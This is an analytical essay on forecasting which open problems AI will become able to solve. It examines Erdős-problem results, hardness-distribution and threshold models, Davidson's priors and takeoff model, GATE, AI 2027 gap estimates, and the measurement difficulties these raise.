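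Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A system could therefore find the right argument for one of Bloom's problems and still run out of money before writing it in Lean.

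By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. This total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### A half-life of 117 years, or of five months?

At AI Impacts' rate of 0.6% a year, mathematicians would solve about 0.4 of 68 conjectures in a year, or 0.07 in two months. People and AI systems solved 17 in about two months, roughly 250 times as many. If a quarter of the remaining open conjectures were solved every two months, their half-life would be about five months.

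That ratio does not measure how much faster mathematics has become. One reason is that it compares conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia with problems that one mathematician picked from one catalogue. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that 685 of the 1,105 problems then in the catalogue, or 62%, were open on 31 October 2025. If we guess that a typical problem was 50 years old, the half-life of Erdős problems was roughly 72 years. At that rate, fewer than one of the 68 would be solved in a year. Bloom also picked problems that looked especially difficult, which should have made them take longer to solve. The choice of comparison group therefore explains little of the difference.

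The dates are a bigger problem. OpenAI released its proofs in October, but its model may have found them over a longer period. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes the initial collection as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, so there are about half as many distinct results as manuscripts. For forecasting, the 17 solutions look more like two or three large events than 17 separate ones, so they are not a good reason to expect another 17 every two months. OpenAI's model has probably already tried many of the remaining 51, and those it failed on are likely to be harder.

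Some of the problems are also related. Seven of Bloom's 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. He notes that one new insight could conceivably settle all seven, though he would be surprised. Three others state the possible answers (five, six or seven) to a single question, how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Proving one would settle all three. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a single method that had already resolved several conjectures at once elsewhere in the catalogue.

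Another difficulty is that problems listed as open have sometimes already been solved. Sawhney and Sellke warn that solutions to Erdős problems are scattered through the literature, and that mathematicians may have forgotten some for decades. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of problem 397, which AI was credited with solving in January 2026 but which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese contest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes a similar point about a project that screened 700 supposedly open problems and reported 13 successes. Those 13 include answers found in the literature, so 13 out of 700 is not the rate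 at which AI produced new proofs.

Such cases distort the comparison by adding to AI's total and making people look slower than they were. They could account for part of the recent change in the catalogue as a whole. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the number of open problems fell by 33 even though Bloom added 112 entries, so between 33 and 145 problems went from open to solved, depending on how many of the new entries were open when added. At a half-life of 72 to 117 years, one would expect three to six. Forgotten answers are less likely among Bloom's 68 problems, because specialists have worked on most of those problems for decades.

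The largest distortion may come from changes in effort. A half-life in calendar years doesn't account for how much people worked on a problem, and a conjecture can go for years without serious work. In 2026, companies and individuals ran AI systems on Erdős problems in large numbers. Human interest had also grown. Quanta Magazine describes how problem 1102, which Erdős posed in 1981, received the first comment on its page in October 2025, from a mathematician named van Doorn. When he posted partial progress in early November, another commenter replied the same day. Nobody has measured how much the effort per problem increased, but if it rose 50-fold, a 250-fold increase in solutions would be only a fivefold gain per unit of effort.

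In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share of papers in which authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI, such as help with a proof, rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. These papers mention 717 named open problems, and the language model labelled 510 of them as resolved. Of the 329 problems for which the papers gave a date, 92 were from before 2000 and 36 were from 2026.

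The 510 are claims made in the papers, and Jin and colleagues did not check the mathematics. Some of the labels are too generous. The oldest "resolved" problem is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Two papers are counted as disproofs of the sum–product conjecture, one of them for the real numbers, but Bloom still considered the version for whole numbers open in August. A progress model fitted to the 510 without correction would count new proofs of old theorems and results about variants as newly solvable problems.

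Extra effort, without any improvement in ability, could explain Astra's two official solutions. At the old rate, the probability of two or more solutions among 68 conjectures in two months would be about one in 500, but if extra effort had raised the rate tenfold, the probability would be about 15%. The stronger evidence for a change in ability is that newer models succeeded on problems 74 and 126 and on many of the OEIS conjectures, where older models had failed with similar budgets.

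### Did the experts know which problems would fall?

With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the sampled OEIS conjectures and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. Neither model solved any of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 per problem. Some of this gap may be due to Lean, since conjectures about whole numbers need less mathematical background than many of Bloom's problems, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

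The organisers of another project, First Proof, collected ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in their own research, with short proofs they had not published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten. These systems could write in ordinary mathematical prose, so the comparison with Bloom's list is rough. Still, the results also suggest that problems one person had recently solved with a short proof were much easier for AI than problems that many people had failed to solve.

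There is much less evidence that experts can predict which of the hard problems will be solved first. On FrontierMath: Open Problems, the first solution came from the lowest tier, as one might expect, but the M23 problem, in the second-highest tier, was solved only five months later. The tiers also rate how much a solution would matter, which is different from how hard it is to find. Bloom did not rank his 68 conjectures. Problem 1 was among the first five to be solved, even though it was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Adamczewski and Bloom had warned that some of the problems might have surprisingly simple solutions, and that even a famous one could be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), even the most impressive AI results in mathematics up to July had come from known techniques.

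Experts may also misjudge how hard a problem is because they are wrong about the answer. Jin and colleagues' language model labelled 510 problems as resolved, of which 181 were conjectures that the papers reported to be false. Every attempt to prove a false conjecture fails, so after enough attempts it looks very hard, even if a disproof is fairly short. AI systems in these tests could try both to prove and to disprove a conjecture from the start. On problem 74, Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that certain infinite graphs exist however strict a condition one imposes on them. Astra found an elementary argument that they do not, and its cheapest disproof cost $47.

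## How can newly solvable problems be built into a model of progress?

The simplest way is to arrange problems on a scale from easy to hard and let the frontier move up it. Call the hardness of a problem h, and let g(h) be the density of problems at that hardness, meaning the number of problems per unit of the scale. At time t the frontier is at F(t), and the best available systems can solve everything below it. When the frontier moves up a little, the number of problems it passes is the distance moved times the density there. So

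newly solvable problems per year = g(F(t)) × dF/dt

where dF/dt is the frontier's speed in units per year.

Suppose a problem's hardness is the effective compute a system needs to solve it, and each tenfold increase counts as one step. If there are 20 problems per step and the frontier climbs half a step a year, 10 problems become solvable each year. If the frontier then enters a stretch with only 4 problems per step, the rate falls to 2 a year, even though effective compute is growing as fast as before. In a stretch with 100 problems per step, the rate rises to 50 a year without any breakthrough.

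Real systems have no sharp frontier, since they solve some hard problems and fail some easier ones. Using a gradual success curve instead, as in item response theory, smooths the transitions between sparse and crowded ranges of difficulty, but gives the same rate as the formula wherever the density of problems is even. A bigger limitation is that the formula needs the density just beyond the frontier. Present systems' results provide little information about that density, so modellers have to get it from another source.

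### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

For a single open problem, g becomes a probability distribution over its possible levels of hardness. In an Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed simple models for problems of unknown difficulty, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor. In an accompanying essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D. D units of effort solve the problem completely, and any less achieves nothing.

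If we don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten, he suggests treating every doubling of effort as equally likely to reach it, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. This is a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose a team has spent 10^3 units of effort on a conjecture without success, and assumes that a solution takes less than 10^13. If the solution is equally likely to fall in each of the ten remaining tenfold steps, raising total effort to 10^4 has a 1/10 chance of success. If that fails, nine steps remain, and raising total effort to 10^5 has a 1/9 chance. This chance is slightly higher, but the second step takes 90,000 units instead of 9,000, so the chance per unit of effort falls ninefold.

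Chances rise after failure here only because of the upper limit. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, one in which the solution has a 50% chance of lying beyond 10^13 (or not existing), and one with no upper limit.

| Next tenfold step, if all earlier ones failed | Solution certainly below 10^13 | 50% chance that it is not | No upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 5% | 10% |
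| 2nd | 11% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5th | 17% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 10th | 100% | 9.1% | 10% |

After nine failures, most people would start to doubt the upper limit rather than feel certain of success. The last column uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds after z units have failed is α/z. The constant α sets how quickly the chance of continued failure shrinks, and an α of about 0.046 gives the 10% in the table. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of already solved problems. He also points out that the distribution wrongly implies that enough effort will certainly solve the problem, since some problems are impossible.

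None of these rules suits a problem we already know something useful about. If a slow exhaustive search would certainly work with 100,000 units of effort, much of the probability belongs at that level. If the solution must also include a long routine part, such as writing a proof in Lean, the total effort can't be less than that part requires. Splitting a problem into parts may not help much, because one part can contain nearly all the difficulty.

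### Failure as evidence of hardness

Tom Davidson took a different approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He estimated when developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He treated each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI and had not. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains the method as a generalisation of a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failed trials, the chance of success on the next one is

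v / (v/f + n)

Here f is the probability of success on the first trial. The number v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formula gives the share of successes among all trials so far, after adding v/f imaginary trials, v of which succeeded.

Laplace's original rule has f = 1/2 and v = 1. Davidson counted 64 years of failure to build AGI, from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, to 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance within the next 16 years. He considers these chances far too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year. With f = 1/300 instead, the chance is 1/364 for the next year and 16/379, or about 4%, for the next 16 years.

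Sixty-four years of failure to build AGI only lower the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/364, so the choice of the starting chance, f, matters far more. Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with broad classes of technology, including ambitious but feasible projects that a serious scientific field is trying to complete. He favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100, but acknowledges that these judgements are highly subjective.

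The definition of a trial matters almost as much. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4% when a trial is a calendar year, 8% when trials are defined by total researcher-years, and 15% when they are defined by the compute used to develop AI. The number of researchers and the amount of compute were both growing quickly, so the same 16 years contain more trials under the last two definitions. For newly solvable problems, effort or compute again seems a better measure than calendar years.

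A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation as reposted on the forum LessWrong, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined, let alone something with a sensible probability. Davidson's answer is that nobody has to believe in the trials, because one can treat the formula as a probability distribution over the total effort needed and judge whether that distribution is reasonable. This addresses what the formula means, but f is still mostly a matter of judgement.

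By this measure, his distribution gives much better odds of success than the worked example for the conjecture. With v = 1 and many failed trials, it behaves like a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so another tenfold increase in the total number of trials has about a 90% chance of success. In the conjecture example, the chance was 10%, even though both distributions are meant for people who know very little about a problem.

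### Why progress can seem to slow when it hasn't

In Davidson's formula, the chance of success falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Something similar happens with a list that mixes easy and hard problems. An unsolved problem's hazard rate is the chance that someone solves it in the next year. Suppose a list has 50 easy problems with a hazard rate of 50% and 50 hard ones with a hazard rate of 1%, and these rates never change.

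| Year | Easy problems left at the start | Hard problems left at the start | Solved during the year | Share of remaining problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25.5 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 49.5 | 13.0 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 6.7 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 45.7 | 0.5 | 1.1% |

By year 10, solvers are as good as ever but have nearly run out of easy problems, so anyone who tracked only the last column would wrongly conclude that progress had almost stopped.

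This effect can also hide improvements. Suppose better AI raises the hazard rate on the hard problems from 1% to 5% at the start of year 2. The total for that year would then be about 15 solved problems, or 20.1% of those remaining. That is below the 25.5% solved in year 1, so a fivefold improvement on the hard problems would look like a slowdown.

The same sorting affects any real list, including the 51 conjectures still unsolved in FrontierMath Erdős. A single half-life for all mathematical conjectures, such as AI Impacts' 117 years, does not account for it. Continually adding easy problems to a list has the opposite effect and can hold the rate of solutions steady, however hard the old problems are.

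One remedy is to rate the problems before anyone attempts them and track the easy and hard ones separately, but this requires accurate ratings. If 10 of the 50 problems in each group belong in the other, the solution rate in the group rated hard starts at 10.8% and falls to 6.5% in the second year, because the 10 easy problems in it account for most of the early solutions and soon run out.

### Distributions of work tasks

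Economists apply the threshold model to the tasks people do at work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured as the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. Their "automation index" is the complexity of the most complex task machines can do, and it grows exponentially at a constant rate. They then vary how tasks are distributed by complexity to see how output and wages change.

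In the business-as-usual scenario, complexity has no upper limit. Tasks become rarer as complexity rises, at a rate that lets automation reach about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. In the two AGI scenarios, complexity has a maximum, and tasks are spread evenly below it on a logarithmic scale, so automation covers the same number of tasks each year until none are left. Every simulation starts with 60.8% of tasks already automated, which gives the following shares for the rest.

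| Scenario | Tasks not automated at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 39% | 37% | 35% | 32% |
| Baseline AGI | 39% | 29% | 20% | 0% |
| Aggressive AGI | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise forever. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete, and output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

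A fourth scenario mixes the two kinds of distribution, so that many tasks are automated within a few years but a long tail of complex ones remains. The mixture effect appears again, and automation slows sharply even though the frontier moves at a constant speed. Wages collapse during the initial burst of automation, then begin to rise around year nine, once the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce.

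Korinek and Suh assume these distributions instead of measuring them. They justify a maximum complexity by the human brain's finite computing capacity, but this doesn't show where the maximum lies. They set it so that full automation takes either 20 or 5 years, because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The model therefore can't provide independent evidence about when AGI will arrive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which presents the same scenarios, calls the distribution of task complexity "the key differentiator" between them.

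Their division of work into tiny tasks also handles open problems poorly. They argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for example, involves defining a goal, drafting, reading and evaluating, which people did long before. By the same reasoning, proving a famous conjecture recombines reading, algebra and checking. A machine might do all of these well and still not find the proof, because the hard part is finding the right combination.

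### How far is it from some tasks to all of them?

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to estimate part of the distribution from evidence. He asked how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that could readily do only 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. ("Readily" means organisations could profitably adopt the AI for the task within a year.) His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

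*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Davidson interpolates for shares between 20% and 100%. If the tasks are spread evenly over the four steps, each step adds 20 percentage points, so a frontier that climbs half a step a year adds 10 points a year. These numbers match the example at the start of this section, which counts problems instead of percentage points.

Four steps is a compromise between several weak pieces of evidence:

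| Evidence | Size of the gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 steps |
| Brain size and intelligence | About 2 steps |
| Tasks that take months may need much longer training | More than 5 steps |
| Practical difficulty of automating only part of a job | A smaller gap |

GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size. Together they would multiply compute by 90,000, or about five steps. The argument from brains starts with data suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. Davidson extrapolates, "heroically" in his words, that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, or two steps.

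In a simple version of the model, where AI does not speed up research, a gap of four steps takes about eight years to cross, but a gap of two steps takes only two to three. The shorter gap takes less than half as long because developers can cover about one step quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. They can do this only once, so it saves proportionally more time on a short gap.

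In Davidson's full model, AI also speeds up AI research, so the frontier's speed, dF/dt, depends on how many research tasks the frontier has already passed. This feedback cuts the time to cross a four-step gap from about 12 years to about five. If the distribution of hardness puts many research tasks just beyond the frontier, passing them would add to the number of newly solvable tasks and then make the frontier move faster. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs together, the median crossing time was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

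The model assumes that the methods of 2020 could have produced AGI with enough compute, and the median estimate of that requirement is 10^36 operations. In the model, better algorithms only reduce the requirement. This rules out Hernandez's "cliffs", beyond which an old method cannot improve. A task that became solvable only through a new kind of method therefore cannot be placed properly on this compute scale.

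### The effect of moving the gap

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes a similar gap in a form that users can change. The share of tasks that AI can automate stays at an initial value, f₀, until effective training compute C reaches a threshold C₀. It then rises evenly on a logarithmic scale until C reaches T, the amount needed to automate everything:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

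By default, f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 operations. Epoch AI puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 operations, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below T. The "gap fraction" is the share of those 10.8 orders of magnitude over which automation happens. Epoch AI gives the default gap fraction as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another, and lets users choose a value between 0.4 and 0.8.

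We can isolate the effect of the gap fraction by ignoring GATE's other mechanisms and assuming that effective compute grows by half a step a year, the trend Epoch AI uses.

| Gap fraction | Years from 2025 until AI automates more than the initial 10% | Percentage points added per tenfold step | Years from 2025 until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13 | 21 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
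| 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 22 |

A larger gap makes automation start earlier and proceed more gradually, but the end date stays the same because T has not changed. In the full model, the end date could change because early automation raises output and leads to more investment in AI. In this simple calculation, the end date depends on T. Epoch AI considers values from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible, and full automation would take about 15 years at the lower value and 31 at the higher.

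That range comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study of "biological anchors", which estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Davidson's 2023 model uses that study's distribution, so the two models' similar central values, 10^36 and 10^36.5, are not independent evidence. Epoch AI also describes the evidence for the gap fraction as weak. The default partly reflects studies that expect a lot of automation within a decade, and the growth in compute expected over that decade then determines where automation starts.

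With the default values, no new tasks become automatable for about ten years after the start of 2025. This already describes AI's abilities poorly, since the best systems of 2026 can solve mathematical problems and long software tasks that earlier systems failed. It might still describe economic effects reasonably well if most of those abilities barely affect output.

GATE makes the frontier depend on the budget for running an AI system as well as for training it, a complication the other task models mostly leave out. By default, using 100 times as much compute to run a model can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute. The increase in running compute is capped at 100,000 times, which lets developers automate a task that needs up to about 300 times as much training compute as their largest run. With training compute growing about threefold a year, that could make a task solvable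 as much as five years earlier, though running the model would be very expensive.

In all three models, 100% means every relevant task that people already do, which excludes open conjectures and machines that nobody knows how to design. A progress model could include such problems by extending the distribution beyond the hardest task people already do, but biological anchors and data on existing jobs would not help much in choosing its shape there.

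### Gaps measured in months

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group now called the AI Futures Project, came with a forecast that covers a narrower set of tasks in more detail. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project has since built a successor, so the forecast dates are mainly of historical interest, but the method is a clear example of how to model problems that no current system can solve.

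It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours, and forecasts when AI will match the best human scores on it. Lifland and Jurkovic then list what such a system would still lack, and arrange these gaps into milestones, each strictly harder than the last. They measure each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates. The table shows the medians.

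| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

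The medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same forecast for RE-Bench, but their median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 and 2032. Most of that difference probably comes from the gaps. The model doesn't simply add the gaps to the calendar, because it also allows AI to speed up research while crossing them.

Some of these numbers come from data, such as the trend in METR's time horizons, but others are closer to guesses. To estimate the gap for working without ready-made feedback, Lifland guessed how many months of progress would make up for removing the scores that systems get during RE-Bench. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work often gives even less feedback, and then kept 10% to 50% of the result, because earlier milestones would have covered the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini combined these ranges into an interval of 0.8 to 45 months,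 which Lifland accepted because it seemed roughly right. FutureSearch's median for the same gap is three times his. METR later found that models do poorly on open-ended tasks, which suggests that the gap is real but does not show how many months of progress it would take to close.

When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single change, eight months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. That affects how quickly the frontier moves, but the estimated gaps stayed the same.

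Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method, which extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a central doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was 10 years of work on METR's scale, which is 80 times as long. If the doubling time stays constant, reaching these horizons takes 45 and 73 months.

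However, they gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a faster pattern, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The required times then shrink to 29 and 37 months, so an 80-fold disagreement about the necessary horizon changes the date by only eight months. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Within four years, AI would therefore be able to do tasks of any length, including ones that take a person a million years.

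The faster pattern rests partly on an assumption about hardness. Lifland and Jurkovic argue that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to be a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If that is also true for AI, long tasks are closer together in hardness than they look. METR's horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, faster than the 4.5 months Lifland and Jurkovic started from. That could be because the long tasks really are closer together in hardness, or just because AI research has sped up.

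## Why is a complete model so hard to build?

A complete model of progress would list the problems that matter, rate how hard each one is, and describe how fast AI becomes able to solve them. One difficulty is that there are two possible explanations for the recent speed-up in METR's time horizons, and we can't determine which is right from the horizons alone.

### One count, two futures

Different versions of a model fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem. In the threshold model, the number of problems that become solvable in a year is the frontier's speed times the density of problems in its path. Suppose 40 problems became solvable last year, and one step on the hardness scale is a tenfold increase in effective compute. The frontier may have moved one step at 40 problems per step, or two steps at 20 per step.

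Physical compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If better algorithms add a factor of 2, effective compute grows tenfold, or one step. If they add a factor of 20, it grows 100-fold, or two steps. Either would explain the 40 problems, with a density of 40 problems per step in the first case and 20 in the second. But if companies stopped increasing their physical compute, the frontier would slow to 0.3 steps a year in the first case and 1.3 in the second. At the same densities, about 12 or 26 problems would become solvable each year.

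The solution is to measure one of the two factors separately. Researchers could measure the algorithmic gain near the frontier, or rate the difficulty of problems before anyone solves them and count how many are at each level. Neither is easy, but even a rough figure would rule out some combinations of the two factors.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) ran into this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, when they used real data to study whether extra researchers, including AI systems that do research, can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the work. The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

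They first compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. Then they assumed that research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models, and added training compute to the same regression. The elasticity fell to −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI that does AI research could plausibly set off runaway progress without new chips under the first estimate, but probably not under the second.

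A complete model is hard to build partly because data is missing. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. They do not claim to know which estimate is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review from September 2026, describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

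### Too few informative results

A model that measures the difficulty of every problem also has many numbers to estimate. If 1,000 problems each have a difficulty on five dimensions, such as knowledge, reasoning and length, the model must estimate 5,000 values. Fifty AI systems that each attempt every problem once produce 50,000 passes and failures, or ten for each value.

However, each problem's five values have to come mostly from its own 50 results. Those results give only a lower bound on difficulty when every system fails, and only an upper bound when every system succeeds. Even if two of the 50 systems succeed, the results contain about as much information as 12 coin tosses, which isn't much for estimating five numbers. The dimensions are also hard to tell apart when the systems that know the most also reason the best, because a failure then doesn't show which demand caused it. Systems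 from the same company also tend to be similar, which adds to the unreliability that Jiang and colleagues found with small sets of systems.

Modellers can reduce the number of unknowns. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes in its abstract that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, so a few dimensions may be enough for tests of that kind. A marker could also assign the five difficulties using written rubrics. Modellers would then need to estimate only the systems' 250 abilities from the results, and not the 5,000 difficulties. A modeller who only wants to forecast how many problems will become solvable could skip the individual values and estimate the overall distribution of hardness, which might need two or three numbers. That model would not predict which problems will be solved, but many forecasts don't require this.

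### Problems that nobody has listed

Some problems can't go into the model because nobody knows about them yet. In his 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, published on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argues that people discover only gradually what large goals such as curing cancer or building human-level AI involve. His main example is the driverless car. A car had to stay in its lane before it could encounter windblown rubbish on real roads, and it had to handle rubbish before it could drive far enough to encounter emergency crews. Nobody he knew of had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. He still considered the cars unready in 2023, after they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

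If a goal has 100 known parts, and solving each part reveals half a new one on average, then 200 parts must be solved in total. If each solved part reveals 0.9 new ones, the total is 1,000, and if each reveals one, the list of unsolved parts never gets shorter. A modeller can estimate this rate from the parts already solved. After 50 solutions, 75 parts would remain at a rate of 0.5 and 95 at a rate of 0.9, a big enough difference to notice. However, the rate may change as more parts are solved.

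Forecasters can also allow for factors they have missed. Lifland and Jurkovic included a gap for these, but the median estimates of its size differed almost fivefold.

A list of what a task requires can also be too long. People once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking in general before it could play chess, but Newman points out that it only needed a suitable search method. He concludes that AI may solve particular tasks sooner than expected even if human-level AI is far off. His own forecast has a mixed record so far. He doubted that success on short, self-contained tasks would lead to success on long ones. AI systems can now do software tasks that take people many hours, but they still do poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, which is closer to what he predicted.

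### Attention, shared methods and hindsight

Developers choose which problems to work on, so the rate of solutions depends on their attention as well as on AI's ability. A surge of attempts can look like an improvement in ability, as with the Erdős problems in 2026.

In a 2026 lecture cited by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures, and that they often leave out the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because the failed attempts aren't counted. It is also hard to tell from the label "open" how much effort people have put into a problem. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the label in Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems roughly means that at least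 one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and did not find one. Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure, and *From Solvers to Research* points out that an obscure problem is not necessarily a difficult one.

FrontierMath Erdős deals with most of this by fixing the list of problems and the budget, which makes it a much better test of ability. But predicting which problems AI will solve next year still requires predicting what people will work on, and a benchmark with a fixed budget can't help with that.

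One method can solve many problems at once, which also complicates the model. If 40 problems each have a 10% chance of being solved this year, the expected number solved is four, regardless of how the problems are related.

| How the problems are related | Expected number solved | Chance that none is solved |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 1.5% |
| Four groups of ten, each solved by one method | 4 | 66% |
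| One method solves all 40 | 4 | 90% |

A year with no solutions would be strong evidence against the 10% estimate in the first row but hardly any evidence in the last. A year with ten solutions might likewise reflect one lucky discovery. Bloom mostly avoided problems whose solutions would immediately settle one another, but it is harder to rule out that one method could solve several of them, such as his seven Sidon-set problems. OpenAI's October 2026 proofs did arrive in families of related results. Counting families instead of problems helps once solutions exist, but before then forecasters mostly have to guess the families and widen their ranges.

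Hindsight can distort hardness ratings. If experts consistently lower a problem's rating from 8 out of 10 to 4 after AI solves it, their latest ratings will make it look as if AI solves only easy problems, however much AI has improved. The lower rating is sometimes fair, though. Newman argues that solving a problem shows what it really required, as with chess. A modeller can keep both ratings, using the earlier one to test how well people predict hardness and the later one to study what AI can do.

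### Who can judge how hard a problem was?

In a 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez said that AI progress was one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure. He thought that judging whether a list of new capabilities shows fast or slow progress takes the same skill that research leads need to work out which ideas are promising and tractable over several years. Few people have this skill, and those who do often disagree. Hernandez didn't consider that a fault, because a field benefits when its research leads pursue different paths, but it means that asking the best judges may not produce one agreed scale.

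Hernandez suggested asking them the easier question of which of two machine learning results was more impressive. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen had people compare pairs of scientific discoveries in this way to study whether science was slowing down. If judges prefer result A to result B three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A three times the value of B, and many such comparisons put all the results on one scale. Hernandez guessed that the study might well find a constant rate of progress.

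Judges can make these comparisons without agreeing on what a rating of 7 means. The results would still measure how impressive a solution seems, which depends on hindsight and on how well the judges know the field. For unsolved problems, the judges would be comparing guesses about what the solutions require.

### What an audit of the evidence found

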